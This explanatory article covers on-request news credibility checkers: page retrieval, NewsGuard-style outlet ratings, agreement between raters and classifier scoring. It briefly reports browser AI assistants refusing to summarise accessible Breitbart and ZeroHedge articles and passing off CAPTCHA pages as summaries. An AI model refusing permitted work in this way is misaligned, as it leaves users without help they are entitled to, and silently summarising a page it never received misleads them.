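# On-request credibility checkers for online news: building them, testing them, and how users respond

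## What an on-request credibility checker does

An on-request credibility checker is software that assesses a piece of online news when a reader asks it to. The reader clicks a browser button, pastes a link into an app or types a question to a chatbot, and seconds later the tool returns a verdict, which may be a label such as "mostly false", a score out of 100, or a sentence or two of explanation. Developers can also send requests from their own programs through a programming interface. Unlike most other software meant to protect readers from false news, these tools give a verdict only on request.

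Credibility is how far a source or text deserves belief. It is broader than veracity, which is whether a particular claim is true. In *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 papers and found no single accepted definition of credibility, but they note that content can lack it without being false. For example, an unsigned article with no sources may still be correct. Many tools therefore detect credibility signals, which are features of a page that count as evidence for or against its credibility, such as named sources or loaded language, and combine them into a score.

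### Verdicts that wait for a question

Some tools show credibility ratings or warnings without the user requesting them. The browser extension NewsGuard shows its journalists' ratings of whole publications next to links in search results and social media feeds (*aedFaCT*, 2023). *FNDaaS* (2022) presents an extension that opens a warning page when a user tries to visit a blacklisted site, and lets the user go back or whitelist the site. An on-request tool avoids these interruptions, but it does not protect users who do not think to ask for a check.

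Human fact-checkers differ in another way, because they choose which claims to check. Journalists at organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact investigate each claim and publish what they find, but the work is slow. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) reports a two-week study in which participants could assess any content they liked, and what they wanted assessed differed from what fact-checking organisations usually cover. An on-request tool accepts whatever page the reader has open, but no journalist has looked at that page. The distinction is less clear when a tool searches a fact-checker's archive for a matching claim, because the answer then comes from journalists.

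In *The Landscape of User-Centered Misinformation Interventions*, Hartwig, Doell and Reuter (2024) screened more than 5,700 publications, kept 163 papers describing 228 interventions, and recorded when each intervention reaches the user. Half of them, 114, appear during exposure, for instance as a label under a post. Another 48 come after exposure, 37 just before it and 6 at the moment of sharing. Only 20, from 18 papers, are "on request of the user", a category the review reserves for interventions that are separate from social media platforms and that users must seek out. One is an Android app that takes a link or a text. Another, Prta, highlights propaganda techniques in an article the user submits. The review also separates active interventions, which force the user to do something such as confirm before sharing, from passive ones, which the user can ignore. A separate app that runs only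 on request is neither, because it plays no part in ordinary scrolling.

That count is probably too low. Hartwig and colleagues left out papers that only test misinformation detection without describing how the result reaches a user. Their search ended in February 2024, and their definition does not clearly cover Grok, the chatbot that X users can summon inside a thread. Still, far more user studies examine labels that appear unasked, and readers have to judge how well those findings apply to on-request checkers. Experts seem to favor the general idea. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) reports that they rate education as most helpful but also widely approve of interventions that provide evidence, which the paper treats as scalable and always available.

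### One request, from click to verdict

*BRENDA* (Botnevik, Sakariassen and Setty, 2020) presents a Chrome extension that is a simple example of how a checker handles a request. The user clicks the extension's icon and chooses whether to check a marked passage or the whole article. A script then sends the marked text or the page's address to a server. The server queries Google for the ten most relevant pages, selects the passages closest to the claim, scores the claim against them and returns the score, which the extension displays in a pop-up. Aletheia, the extension that Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) describe in *Verify as You Go*, uses a language model to judge claims instead of BRENDA's older neural network, but its requests go through much the same steps, and information can be lost at each one.

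An on-request checker runs only when a reader has a doubt and clicks. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that social media users share more than 75% of links without opening them, and people who do not open an article seem unlikely to have it checked. Those who do ask may submit only what they saw in the feed. The paper gives the example of a headline and photograph that suggest a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, when the full article stresses public concern about aggressive operations against ordinary immigrants. Every word of such a headline can be accurate, and a tool that receives only the headline does not have the article to compare it with.

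Next, the tool needs the page's text. An extension can copy the text already open in the browser, including text that a subscriber has paid for. Alternatively, it can send only the address and have the server download its own copy. This is simpler to build but much easier to get wrong. For example, a server without a subscription may receive only the opening lines of a paywalled article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) audited the summary buttons in three browsers, using paid accounts so that the assistants would get whole articles rather than truncated previews.

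A checker can also fail to retrieve a page's text when there is no paywall. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 7,293 web pages with a simple automated download. About 60% returned the status code for success, but 20.9% of those responses lacked the page's main content and contained only an empty frame that scripts were meant to fill, a test for robots, an error page or a consent notice. Because other requests were refused or hit dead links, fewer than half of all the pages yielded usable text. Most of the pages were sources cited in answers to expert questions, not news. Retrieval may work better for news, since *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which retrieved 58.3% of nearly 400,000 pages cited by search-using chatbots, had its highest success rate on news sites.

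A failed download does the most harm when nobody notices it. In the first round of the browser audit, Chrome's assistant produced 14,212 texts that passed for valid summaries. Xia and colleagues discarded 484 of them, compared with 2 for Edge, because the page on screen had been showing a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps automated visitors out. A credibility checker built on an assistant with this fault could issue a verdict on an article it never received. The browsers also consistently declined to summarise pages from Breitbart and ZeroHedge, even though the articles were accessible and readers may well want to check both outlets.

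Site owners use a file named robots.txt to list what automated programs may fetch. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A server that follows these files can therefore obtain unreliable pages more easily than reliable ones, both when it downloads the article and when it looks for evidence.

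After fetching the page, the tool has to separate the article from the menus, advertisements and links to other stories around it. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, compared 13 programs that do this on 1,497 pages. The best scored about 0.93 on articles, where 1 means that the extracted words match the true text exactly. Scores were much lower on forum threads and product pages. Goose3 let through only 2.4% of the unwanted snippets Foley tested for, but it also missed half of the required ones. Resiliparse found three quarters of the required snippets but admitted 22.8% of the unwanted ones. Either error can seriously affect a credibility score, because a missing paragraph may have named the source, and a leftover "You won't believe" link adds sensational language that the reporter never wrote. Liu and Srikanth (2026) stress in *PACE* that general-purpose extractors are often brittle on a publisher's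 own page layout and on details outside the main text. Those details include bylines and dates, which many scoring schemes use.

A checker can use a classifier, a language model, retrieval, or a combination of these to score news. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items. After training on sentences marked "claim" or "not a claim", it can pick out the checkable sentences in a new article. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Given a highway agency's notice and asked whether it supports the claim that a bridge is closed, the model writes an answer. Retrieval means searching the web or a database for evidence, such as the agency's notice, before giving a verdict. BRENDA combines a classifier with retrieval. When given a whole article, it ranks the sentences by how much they deserve checking and automatically verifies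 only the top one. The user can explore the others, but a user in a hurry will treat that one result as a verdict on the whole article.

The scorer usually produces a number, which the tool must turn into a verdict. Srba and colleagues report that the field has no standard scale, so each developer picks the cut-offs. If every score above 0.5 is shown as "false", users can't tell a 0.51 from a 0.97. The cut-off also affects which mistakes the tool makes, as measured by precision (the share of flagged items that are false) and recall (the share of false items that are flagged). If users submit 100 false articles among many sound ones, and the tool flags 50 articles, of which 40 are false, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A lower cut-off would normally catch more of the false articles but also flag more of the sound ones.

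Real systems show the same trade-off between precision and recall. Li and colleagues tested how well models spot misleading headline-and-image previews when given the full article. One small model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.42, so its warnings were mostly right but it missed more than half of the misleading previews. A variant that reasons at length before answering had a higher recall, 0.71, but a lower precision, 0.69. BRENDA's classifier has a precision of 0.913 and a recall of 0.937, but these figures measure how well it picks out sentences worth checking, not whether BRENDA's verdicts are right.

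A verdict scale also needs a "could not read the page" option. Zhang argues that programs which fetch pages should report the outcome of each fetch explicitly. This is especially important for a credibility checker, because readers can easily mistake "no evidence found" for a judgement on the article.

A checker shows the reader only a small part of what it computed. In a comparison of eleven earlier browser extensions, Sallami and Aïmeur list eight that gave no explanation with their result. The reader then has to decide what to do with the result, and researchers distinguish between trust and reliance. Trust is a user's stated willingness to depend on the tool, as when a reader says in a survey that the checker seems dependable. Reliance is following the verdict, as when a reader sees "false" and does not share the article. Either can occur without the other. Users over-rely on a checker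 when they follow a wrong verdict and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. Over-reliance is a documented risk. Hartwig and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-based credibility indicators influenced participants even when the AI was wrong.

### Outlet, article or claim

A credibility checker can judge the outlet, the article or the article's central claim, and its answer can be quite different depending on which one it scores. In an invented example, a regional newspaper called the *Marlow Bay Courier* has named owners, a corrections page and a long clean record. It publishes an article under the headline "Poisoned taps: the scandal they hid from parents". The article names two officials and links to a laboratory report, but it also relies on unnamed "furious insiders". Its central claim is that tests found lead above the legal limit in the water of four schools, but the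 laboratory report lists only one.

Three credibility checkers can give different verdicts on the same article. One that scores the outlet returns "reliable". One that scores the text returns "mixed", because the article's named officials and link raise the score while its headline and insider sources lower it. One that checks the claim finds a laboratory report that contradicts it and returns "false". All three are working correctly, but they assess different things, and a reader who sees only a green, amber or red icon cannot tell what the tool assessed.

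An outlet rating is a score for a whole publication that the tool applies to everything it publishes. *PROVENANCE* (2021) notes that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, bases its evaluations on a site's publication history, not on the content the user is looking at. Srba and colleagues call the assessment of content the most fundamental level, because judgements about posts commonly feed into judgements about whoever published them. Applying an outlet rating to a single article instead judges the article by its publisher, so the *Courier*'s rating will be right about most of its articles but wrong about this story.

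A text score has the opposite weakness. It can detect sloppy sourcing at an excellent paper, but it would give a high score to a careful forgery with invented officials and a sober headline. The claim check comes closest to what people usually mean by "is this true?", but it has the narrowest scope. The same *Courier* article may also report, correctly, that the council has voted to replace the pipes. If the reader had marked that sentence, the verdict would have been "true", which again would not show whether the article as a whole was credible.

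The choice also determines which information lost on the way to the checker affects the result. An outlet rating needs only the web address, so a paywall doesn't affect it. A claim check can work without the article if the reader quotes the claim accurately, but it fails when the evidence is unavailable. The text score depends on a complete and clean copy of the article. If the *Courier* put up a paywall and the server received only the headline and the first paragraph, the extracted text would no longer include the officials and the laboratory link, and the score would drop even though the article itself hadn't changed.

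## Rating the outlet, and where the labels come from

The simplest credibility checker looks up the outlet's rating without analyzing the article. When the reader clicks, the tool extracts the domain (the part of the web address that names the site), finds it in a list of outlet ratings and shows the score.

The tool must follow a shortened link to its destination before it can look up the outlet, as *Friends as Sensors* (2026) did with links in tweets. It also needs a rule for sites that host other people's material, because one rating for the whole domain is nearly useless there. In *News Source Credibility in the Eyes of Different Assessors*, Mensio and Alani traced fact-checked claims back to their domains, and many led to Facebook, YouTube or a web archive. For ordinary news sites, the verdict depends on the ratings in the table, so it matters who assigned them and how.

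### How NewsGuard scores a site

NewsGuard, which Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria and their weights. Each is pass or fail, so a site gets all the points or none. If a criterion doesn't apply, for instance because the site carries no advertising, the site gets the points anyway. The last column below scores the *Marlow Bay Courier*, the invented newspaper with the misleading story about lead in school water.

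| Criterion | Points | *Courier* |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or badly misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 | 0 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 | 0 |
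| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact details or biographies | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** |

The *Courier* has a corrections page, but its last correction appeared fourteen months ago. NewsGuard fails a site on corrections if it has published none in the past twelve months, whatever its written policy. The paper also runs paid articles under the heading "From Our Partners", which NewsGuard considers too vague for readers to understand. Its score of 80 puts it in the "Generally Credible" band (75 to 99). The water story probably didn't lower that score. A site fails the headline criterion only if it often publishes deceptive headlines, and one bad story in a long clean record would not normally fail it on false content.

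NewsGuard treats any site scoring below 60 as unreliable. Because the score is a sum, very different sites can get the same score. An outlet that regularly publishes falsehoods fails the first criterion and usually the second, since NewsGuard lists failing the first among the reasons for failing the second. If it passes everything else, it still scores 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". Another outlet could score 60 without publishing anything false, by failing on corrections, opinion, ownership and advertising. The four transparency criteria total only 25 points, so a site that fails all of them can still score 75.

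An analyst drafts each rating with a written explanation, called a Nutrition Label, and contacts the site for comment if it seems likely to fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the label. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. It also acknowledges that pass-fail scoring loses precision, and that a professional newsroom still loses five points if it withholds its reporters' names because they are in danger. The company used to show a green icon for scores of 60 or more and a red one for lower scores, but it now displays the number itself to show more nuance, according to its *Note to Users*. Satire sites and platforms for user-generated content get a description and no score. A checker that imports the table should show these as "not scored", because converting a missing score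 to zero would label a humour site as the least credible kind of news.

### A chatbot that answers only from rated outlets

In June 2026 the company launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers questions about the news and checks claims on request. It uses outlet ratings to choose the chatbot's sources. NewsGuard has rated more than 36,000 sources, and the chatbot draws on about 12,000 of them (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard excludes any source that promotes provably false claims, is run by a hostile foreign state, or scores below 60. It needs the rule on false claims because, as the arithmetic above shows, an outlet can publish falsehoods and still reach 60. The chatbot also consults a catalogue of 64,000 false claims that NewsGuard's journalists have debunked, and it is supposed to cite the debunking when a user asks about one. By September the service had reached five European countries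 (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

This design keeps out sites that exist to spread hoaxes, but it does nothing about mistakes in approved outlets. The *Courier* would be in the pool, and so would its claim about four schools, unless someone had already added it to the catalogue.

It is also unclear how much better the restricted chatbot is than an ordinary one. NewsGuard justifies it with its own audits, in which eleven leading AI models repeated false claims 35% of the time. Those prompts concerned controversial claims that NewsGuard had already debunked, so the figure is not an error rate for everyday news questions, and the launch statement has no matching figure for NewsGuard AI. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells reliability labels, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*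 (2026), which reports a test run with NewsGuard, is more favorable to ordinary chatbots, which failed less often than search engines did.

### How far raters agree

A developer could use any careful rater's table if several such raters independently reached the same scores. Mensio and Alani compared six assessors: NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), the crowdsourced service Web of Trust, a list called OpenSources, and two bodies that check whether newsrooms or fact-checkers follow published standards. For each pair, they calculated the share of one assessor's sites that the other had also rated, which averaged only 0.276.

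Some of this gap comes from the difference in list size. Web of Trust had rated 308,155 of the sites looked up and NewsGuard 2,795, so NewsGuard could not have covered even 1% of the larger list. But NewsGuard and MBFC had lists of similar length, and they also overlapped little. Aker, Kevin and Bontcheva (2019), in *Credibility and Transparency of News Sources*, looked up 2,714 sites from MBFC's list and found NewsGuard scores for 673, about a quarter. NewsGuard has since rated many more sites, so these coverage figures are out of date.

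For sites rated by more than one assessor, Mensio and Alani converted the scores to a scale from −1 to +1 and compared them by cosine similarity, which treats each assessor's scores as a vector and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. NewsGuard, MBFC and Web of Trust agreed strongly overall but disagreed sharply on some sites. For example, Web of Trust's users rated ZeroHedge 90% trustworthy, while NewsGuard gave it a completely negative score.

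Cosine similarity can overstate agreement. Suppose one assessor gives two sites 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The assessors disagree about which site is better, but the cosine similarity is 0.85 because all four scores are positive. Correlation is a stricter test because it measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Lin and colleagues that found a high correlation, 0.81, between MBFC and NewsGuard. The best-known professional raters therefore seem to rank outlets in much the same order.

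Raters can still disagree about where to set the threshold for passing an outlet. Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022), in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, compared NewsGuard's ratings of 31 Italian outlets with ratings made under the rules of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that scores the risk of disinformation. The two sets of ratings agreed on 24 outlets (77.4%), passing 20 and failing 4. The other 7 passed under NewsGuard's rules but failed under GDI's.

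That percentage overstates their agreement, because two raters who pass most outlets will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The counts above give a kappa of about 0.42, which is fairly weak. Whenever the two disagreed, GDI was stricter. Pratelli and Petrocchi traced the disagreement mainly to criteria about stated policies, such as whether a site publishes its funding and ownership. They rightly found this odd, because such statements ought to be easier to verify than the tone of an article. They suspect that the two organisations' annotators worked differently.

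Vague instructions can produce the same problem within a single team. In *Improving the Reliability of Health Information Credibility Assessments*, Fernández-Pichel, Meyer and colleagues (2023) had four of their own researchers rate 12 health web pages using the guidelines of an established research competition. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.6. Krippendorff's minimum for usable labels is 0.667. The guidelines were long and unnumbered, gave no cut-offs between low, medium and high credibility, and used words such as "authoritativeness" that the raters interpreted differently.

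The researchers replaced them with six short rules arranged as a flowchart. For example, a page from a hospital or university gets the top score, and a page that exists to sell something gets zero. Alpha rose to 0.88 on the same pages and 0.93 on 12 new ones. But these raters had written the rules themselves. When four colleagues from outside the project joined, three of them without training, alpha fell to 0.72. Some raters could not decide whether a dentist's blog with a booking button was expert advice or advertising.

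Clear rules make raters more consistent but do not make their ratings correct. If every rater gives a hospital's page the top score, they agree perfectly even when the page is wrong. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their labels match a document's actual credibility.

### Choosing labels for a classifier

Many developers also use outlet ratings to train a classifier, which then learns one rater's standard, including verdicts that other raters would dispute. A classifier that perfectly reproduced NewsGuard's verdicts on the 31 Italian outlets would be 100% accurate against NewsGuard but 77.4% accurate against GDI. An accuracy figure in a product description therefore means little without the rater's name.

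Merging several tables gives better coverage and shows where raters disagree, but it requires converting their ratings to a common scale. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* converts many raters' assessments to a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0 to every site on an Italian blacklist and 1 to every university in the Shanghai Ranking. The compilers' choices are reasonable, but a classifier will learn them as if they were observations. A developer who keeps only the sites on which raters agree gets cleaner labels but loses the borderline outlets that users are most likely to ask about. It seems better to keep those outlets and label them "disputed", so that the tool can learn to give an uncertain verdict.

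The label should also match the verdict the tool shows the user. If the verdict is "this site often publishes false stories", NewsGuard's first criterion is a better label than the total score, which also depends on whether the site labels its advertising and provides staff biographies. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models judge news brands, describes MBFC's ratings as contested and centred on English-language media, and treats them as one professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet.

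Giving every article the rating of its outlet turns a few hundred ratings into thousands of labelled articles with almost no work. The *Courier*'s water story would then go into the training data as an example of reliable journalism. The classifier may also learn to recognise the outlet's house style rather than credibility, which inflates its test results if articles from the same outlet appear in both the training and test data.

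### Automating the rating

Journalists cannot rate every site, so researchers have tried to predict the scores journalists would give. Aker and colleagues used measures of popularity. For the 673 sites with NewsGuard scores, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the number of links from other sites, search-ranking scores and social media followers. Links from educational and government sites had the strongest correlations, 0.72 and 0.70, after a logarithmic transformation, which makes a rise from 10 links to 100 count as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000. Facebook likes had a weak negative correlation.

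A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half the variation in scores, and Aker and colleagues did not build a model to predict the rest. Links also take years to accumulate, so a new site has few of them whether it is a careful local start-up or a publisher of hoaxes. This makes the method weakest on the sites that no journalist has rated yet.

Another approach is to give a language model the journalists' own questions. In *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) took 352 articles from 34 Italian publishers, removed the names of outlets and authors, and asked GPT-4o and two of three human experts the same questions about each article. The questions covered five of GDI's criteria and the type of article. GPT-4o agreed well with the experts on whether an article negatively targeted a person or group (kappa 0.71).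 It agreed much less on bias (0.21) and sensational language (0.17), mostly because it found more of both than the experts did.

When the researchers reduced four possible answers to two, such as "biased" and "unbiased", kappa rose to 0.48 for bias and 0.55 for sensational language. It rose because most of the model's errors had been between neighbouring answers, and the coarser scale hid them. These figures also exclude every article on which the experts disagreed with each other, so they describe the easier cases. The model could not assess ownership, funding or editorial policy, because an article's text rarely includes that information.

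In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could rate an outlet from its homepage. They started with 7,715 English-language sites, half of which NewsGuard considered reliable, and kept the 2,302 that were still active and had enough text. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 then labelled each site reliable or unreliable, without being given a definition of either term. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable sites, 33% of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable. Among sites that MBFC rates as medium credibility, Gemini called 52% unreliable and GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable.

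The models gave keywords to explain their ratings, including "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable sites. The homepage words they marked as decisive included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state". The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compares six models with experts and other human evaluators, and concludes that models often match the experts' ratings but may do so through word associations instead of by applying standards. For a credibility checker, this matters most when those associations lead to the wrong rating, as when a reliable site reports on a conspiracy theory or a propaganda site adopts a neutral tone.

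Asking a model about an outlet by name works less well. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, audited eight models and found that larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information. Eldifrawi and colleagues, citing a later version of the audit, report that the models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with each other but only about 0.50 with those of human experts. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the models may share the same mistakes.

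The most promising results so far come from rating an outlet through a sample of its articles. Eldifrawi and colleagues collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets, split equally between those MBFC rates as low, medium and high credibility. Their system does not use the outlet's name. A language model, Llama 3.3, checks whether each article is factual (after a Google search), biased or propagandistic, and whether its headline is deceptive. A decision tree, a classifier made of a sequence of yes-or-no tests, then turns the results into a rating for the outlet.

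Recent articles count for more. An article's weight is 1/(*r* − *y* + 1), where *y* is the year it appeared and *r* is the year of the outlet's newest article. For one outlet, the researchers had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article has a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so it accounts for 1/1.4, or 71%, of the total weight. The model misjudged that article, so the outlet got the wrong rating.

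The system matched MBFC's three-level rating for 88.4% of outlets, or 83.4% without the weights. It matched 92% on 60 outlets whose articles had all appeared after Llama 3.3's release, which suggests that it was not relying on memorized reputations. GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% on the full set and 55.7% on the newer one. The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-5.5, which was given at most five articles per outlet in the main test, while the system used every available article, about 84 on average. The system's decision tree had also been trained on MBFC's ratings, so it had learned MBFC's cutoffs between levels.

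Small samples caused most of the errors. The researchers had only one article from Fox News, which was neutral and accurate, so the system rated the outlet highly credible, while MBFC rates it low. The system made no errors on outlets with eight or more articles. An on-request tool probably couldn't gather eight articles in the few seconds a user will wait, so a developer would have to rate outlets in advance or accept a delay on the first request for a new site.

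### What an outlet rating is good for

The main argument for outlet ratings is that looking one up is nearly instant and works even for articles the tool cannot read. *Friends as Sensors* cites research suggesting that the ratings are stable over time, so a table of them does not go out of date quickly. It is also hard to manipulate a rating with a single forged article, because a record of corrections and named staff takes much longer to build.

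The most obvious objection to rating outlets is that many sites have no rating, and propagandists can abandon a domain once it gets a bad one. Mensio and Alani note that OpenSources went offline after many of the sites on its list had closed or changed their names. Rating sites automatically from their articles helps with new sites that have published enough to sample. A checker should label the rest "not rated".

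The other objection is that a good outlet can publish a bad article, as the *Courier* did with its water story. Such articles are uncommon in well-rated outlets, so across a whole week of reading the rating will usually be right. That is less reassuring for an on-request tool, because people tend to ask about stories that look wrong to them, and those are likely to include a higher share of bad articles from good outlets. Microsoft, whose browser has offered NewsGuard's ratings, tells users that the ratings apply to entire sites and not to specific articles. A checker should put the same warning next to the score.

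For most tools, the outlet rating works best as background to a check of the article or claim. A user can learn from the rating that the *Courier* is usually accurate, and from the claim check that the laboratory found lead in only one school. In a field experiment with NewsGuard's extension, researchers tested whether seeing such ratings changes what people read.

### Charges of political bias

Conservative critics have accused NewsGuard of bias for years. InfluenceWatch reports complaints that it favours traditional newspapers and marks down conservative outlets, which NewsGuard denies. An article in The Patriot Post (2023) calls the ratings subjective and objects to the New York Times's perfect score. The argument has grown more heated as NewsGuard licenses its data to AI companies. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, Sibarium (2026) accuses NewsGuard of rating Chinese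 propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources.

NewsGuard answers that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections, and says that it asks sites for comment before failing them and publishes their complaints. Its early ratings did not simply follow party lines. The Center for Public Integrity reported that MSNBC and Fox News both barely passed, the Wall Street Journal got a perfect score, and the liberal Daily Kos got a red warning. In 2019 NewsGuard reversed its negative rating of the Daily Mail's website after an executive there challenged it. Nieman Lab quotes NewsGuard as admitting, "We made a mistake".

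The reply about corrections is a good one for the criteria on corrections, ownership and advertising. It is weaker for the two criteria with the most weight, worth 40 points together, because they depend on an analyst's judgement of what is seriously misleading. Analysts could apply those rules in good faith and still look harder for errors on one side.

Average scores cannot show whether raters are biased against right-wing sites. Among the sites that Aker and colleagues collected, the 85 that MBFC classed as left averaged 77 points and the 60 it classed as right averaged 61. Left-centre and right-centre sites had nearly equal averages, at 94 and 92. Biased raters could produce the gap between left and right, but so could accurate raters if the right-wing sites in the sample published more falsehoods. Mensio and Alani found that NewsGuard's ratings generally agreed with fact-checkers' verdicts,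 which counts in its favour but will not persuade critics who think fact-checkers share its politics.

Replacing the journalists with a language model would probably not end the dispute. Loru and colleagues tested three models against NewsGuard's ratings, and all three misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The models therefore rated right-leaning outlets more harshly than NewsGuard did, and conservatives accuse NewsGuard of bias.

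## Scoring an article from its own text

A tool that scores an article's own text can distinguish the *Courier*'s water story from the newspaper's better reporting, and it works on sites that nobody has rated.

### From words to a probability

To build a text classifier, a developer first collects articles labelled reliable or unreliable, often by giving each article its outlet's rating. A program then converts every article into numbers called features. Some features count things such as exclamation marks, quotations or words per sentence. Others measure emotional language using a lexicon, a list that scores words for the fear or anger they convey. Features can also describe the layout, such as the number of pictures or the typeface. Many classifiers just count words and short phrases, giving more weight to those that appear often in one article but rarely in others.

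Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get a total, *z*. It then converts *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The table applies it to the water story, using three features and invented weights.

| Feature | *Courier* | Weight | Contribution to *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | +0.7 |
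| Loaded words per 100 words | 3 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Named sources | 2 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Average sentence length in words | 18 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.1** |

With *z* at −0.1, *p* is 1/(1 + e^0.1), or 0.475, so the classifier gives the article a 47.5% probability of being unreliable. Under these weights, one more loaded word per 100 multiplies the odds of "unreliable" by e^0.8, about 2.2, and one more named source roughly halves them.

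In a real classifier, the weights come from training. The program predicts a probability for a labelled article, measures the error, and changes each weight in proportion to that error and to the feature's value. Suppose the water story is in the training data, labelled "reliable" because the *Courier* has a good rating. The label sets the target at 0, but the program predicts 0.475. With a step size of 0.01, it lowers the weight on loaded words by 0.01 × 0.475 × 3, or about 0.014. The wrong label has made the classifier slightly more tolerant of loaded language. The program repeats this over thousands of articles until the fit stops improving.

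A threshold then turns the probability into a verdict. The water story passes if the tool flags articles above 0.5, but fails if the threshold is 0.4. A tool with three verdicts might show "credible" below 0.3, "not credible" above 0.7 and "mixed" in between, so it would label the water story "mixed".

If an editor tones the story down to one loaded word per 100 and changes nothing else, *z* drops to −1.7 and the probability to 0.15. The verdict becomes "credible", although the article still claims that four schools have lead in their water. Now suppose an angry local blogger correctly reports that the laboratory found lead in one school. The post has the same number of named sources and sentence length, but five loaded words per 100, so its probability is 0.82 and the verdict is "not credible".

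Classifiers like this are small enough to run inside a browser. *News Credibility Analyzer*, a Chrome extension last updated in August 2025, combines logistic regression with a second simple classifier and uses 295 text features. It takes about 29 milliseconds per page and sends nothing to a server, but it runs automatically rather than on request. Its developer warns that it will flag some legitimate articles and that its training data comes mainly from political news of the 2016 election era. A classifier whose vocabulary dates from that period has no weights for names and topics that appeared later.

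### Detecting credibility signals

A reader can't tell from a probability of 0.475 what is wrong with the article. A checker can instead detect separate credibility signals, such as a clickbait headline or a logical fallacy, and then show them or combine them into a score, as Srba and colleagues describe.

Many of these systems draw on the same list of signals. The Credibility Coalition, a group of researchers and practitioners, drafted about 100 signals for web pages. In 2017 it formed a group within the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards, and that group expanded the list to more than 200, though it is still an informal draft. Developers have very little data for learning how much weight to give each signal. One of the few datasets in which people marked individual signals has only 40 articles. Among its content signals, only clickbait headlines and slippery-slope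 arguments remained useful for predicting experts' credibility ratings.

Avilés Podgurski, Zaczynska and Rehm (2022), in *Evaluating Web Content Using the W3C Credibility Signals*, set the weights themselves. Their system measures 23 signals, most of them from the W3C list, and gives each a sub-score *s* between 0 and 1. Emotional words have the highest weight, 0.7, while clickbait has 0.5 and a named author 0.1. They expected poor pages to do well on most signals and badly on a few, so their formula increases the influence of low sub-scores:

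final weight = *w* × (2 − *m*), where *m* is 2*s* − 0.5, kept between 0 and 1

A sub-score of 0.75 or more leaves the weight *w* unchanged, 0.5 multiplies it by 1.5, and 0.25 or less doubles it. An obvious clickbait headline therefore has a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.5.

Avilés Podgurski and colleagues tested the system on 100 fake and 100 real news pages, counting a score below 0.5 as "fake". It flagged 94 pages, of which 60 were fake, and classified 126 of the 200 correctly (63%). On another 242 pages, which people had rated from 1 to 5, it matched the rating 28% of the time. The researchers compare this with 20% for random guessing, but 109 of those pages had a rating of 4, so a program that gave every page a 4 would have scored 45%. The results may also be too favorable, because the researchers used the same pages to help set the weights.

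Only two signals, emotional language and a web address containing .org, .gov or .edu, had a statistically significant link with credibility in both sets of pages. The web address is not part of the text.

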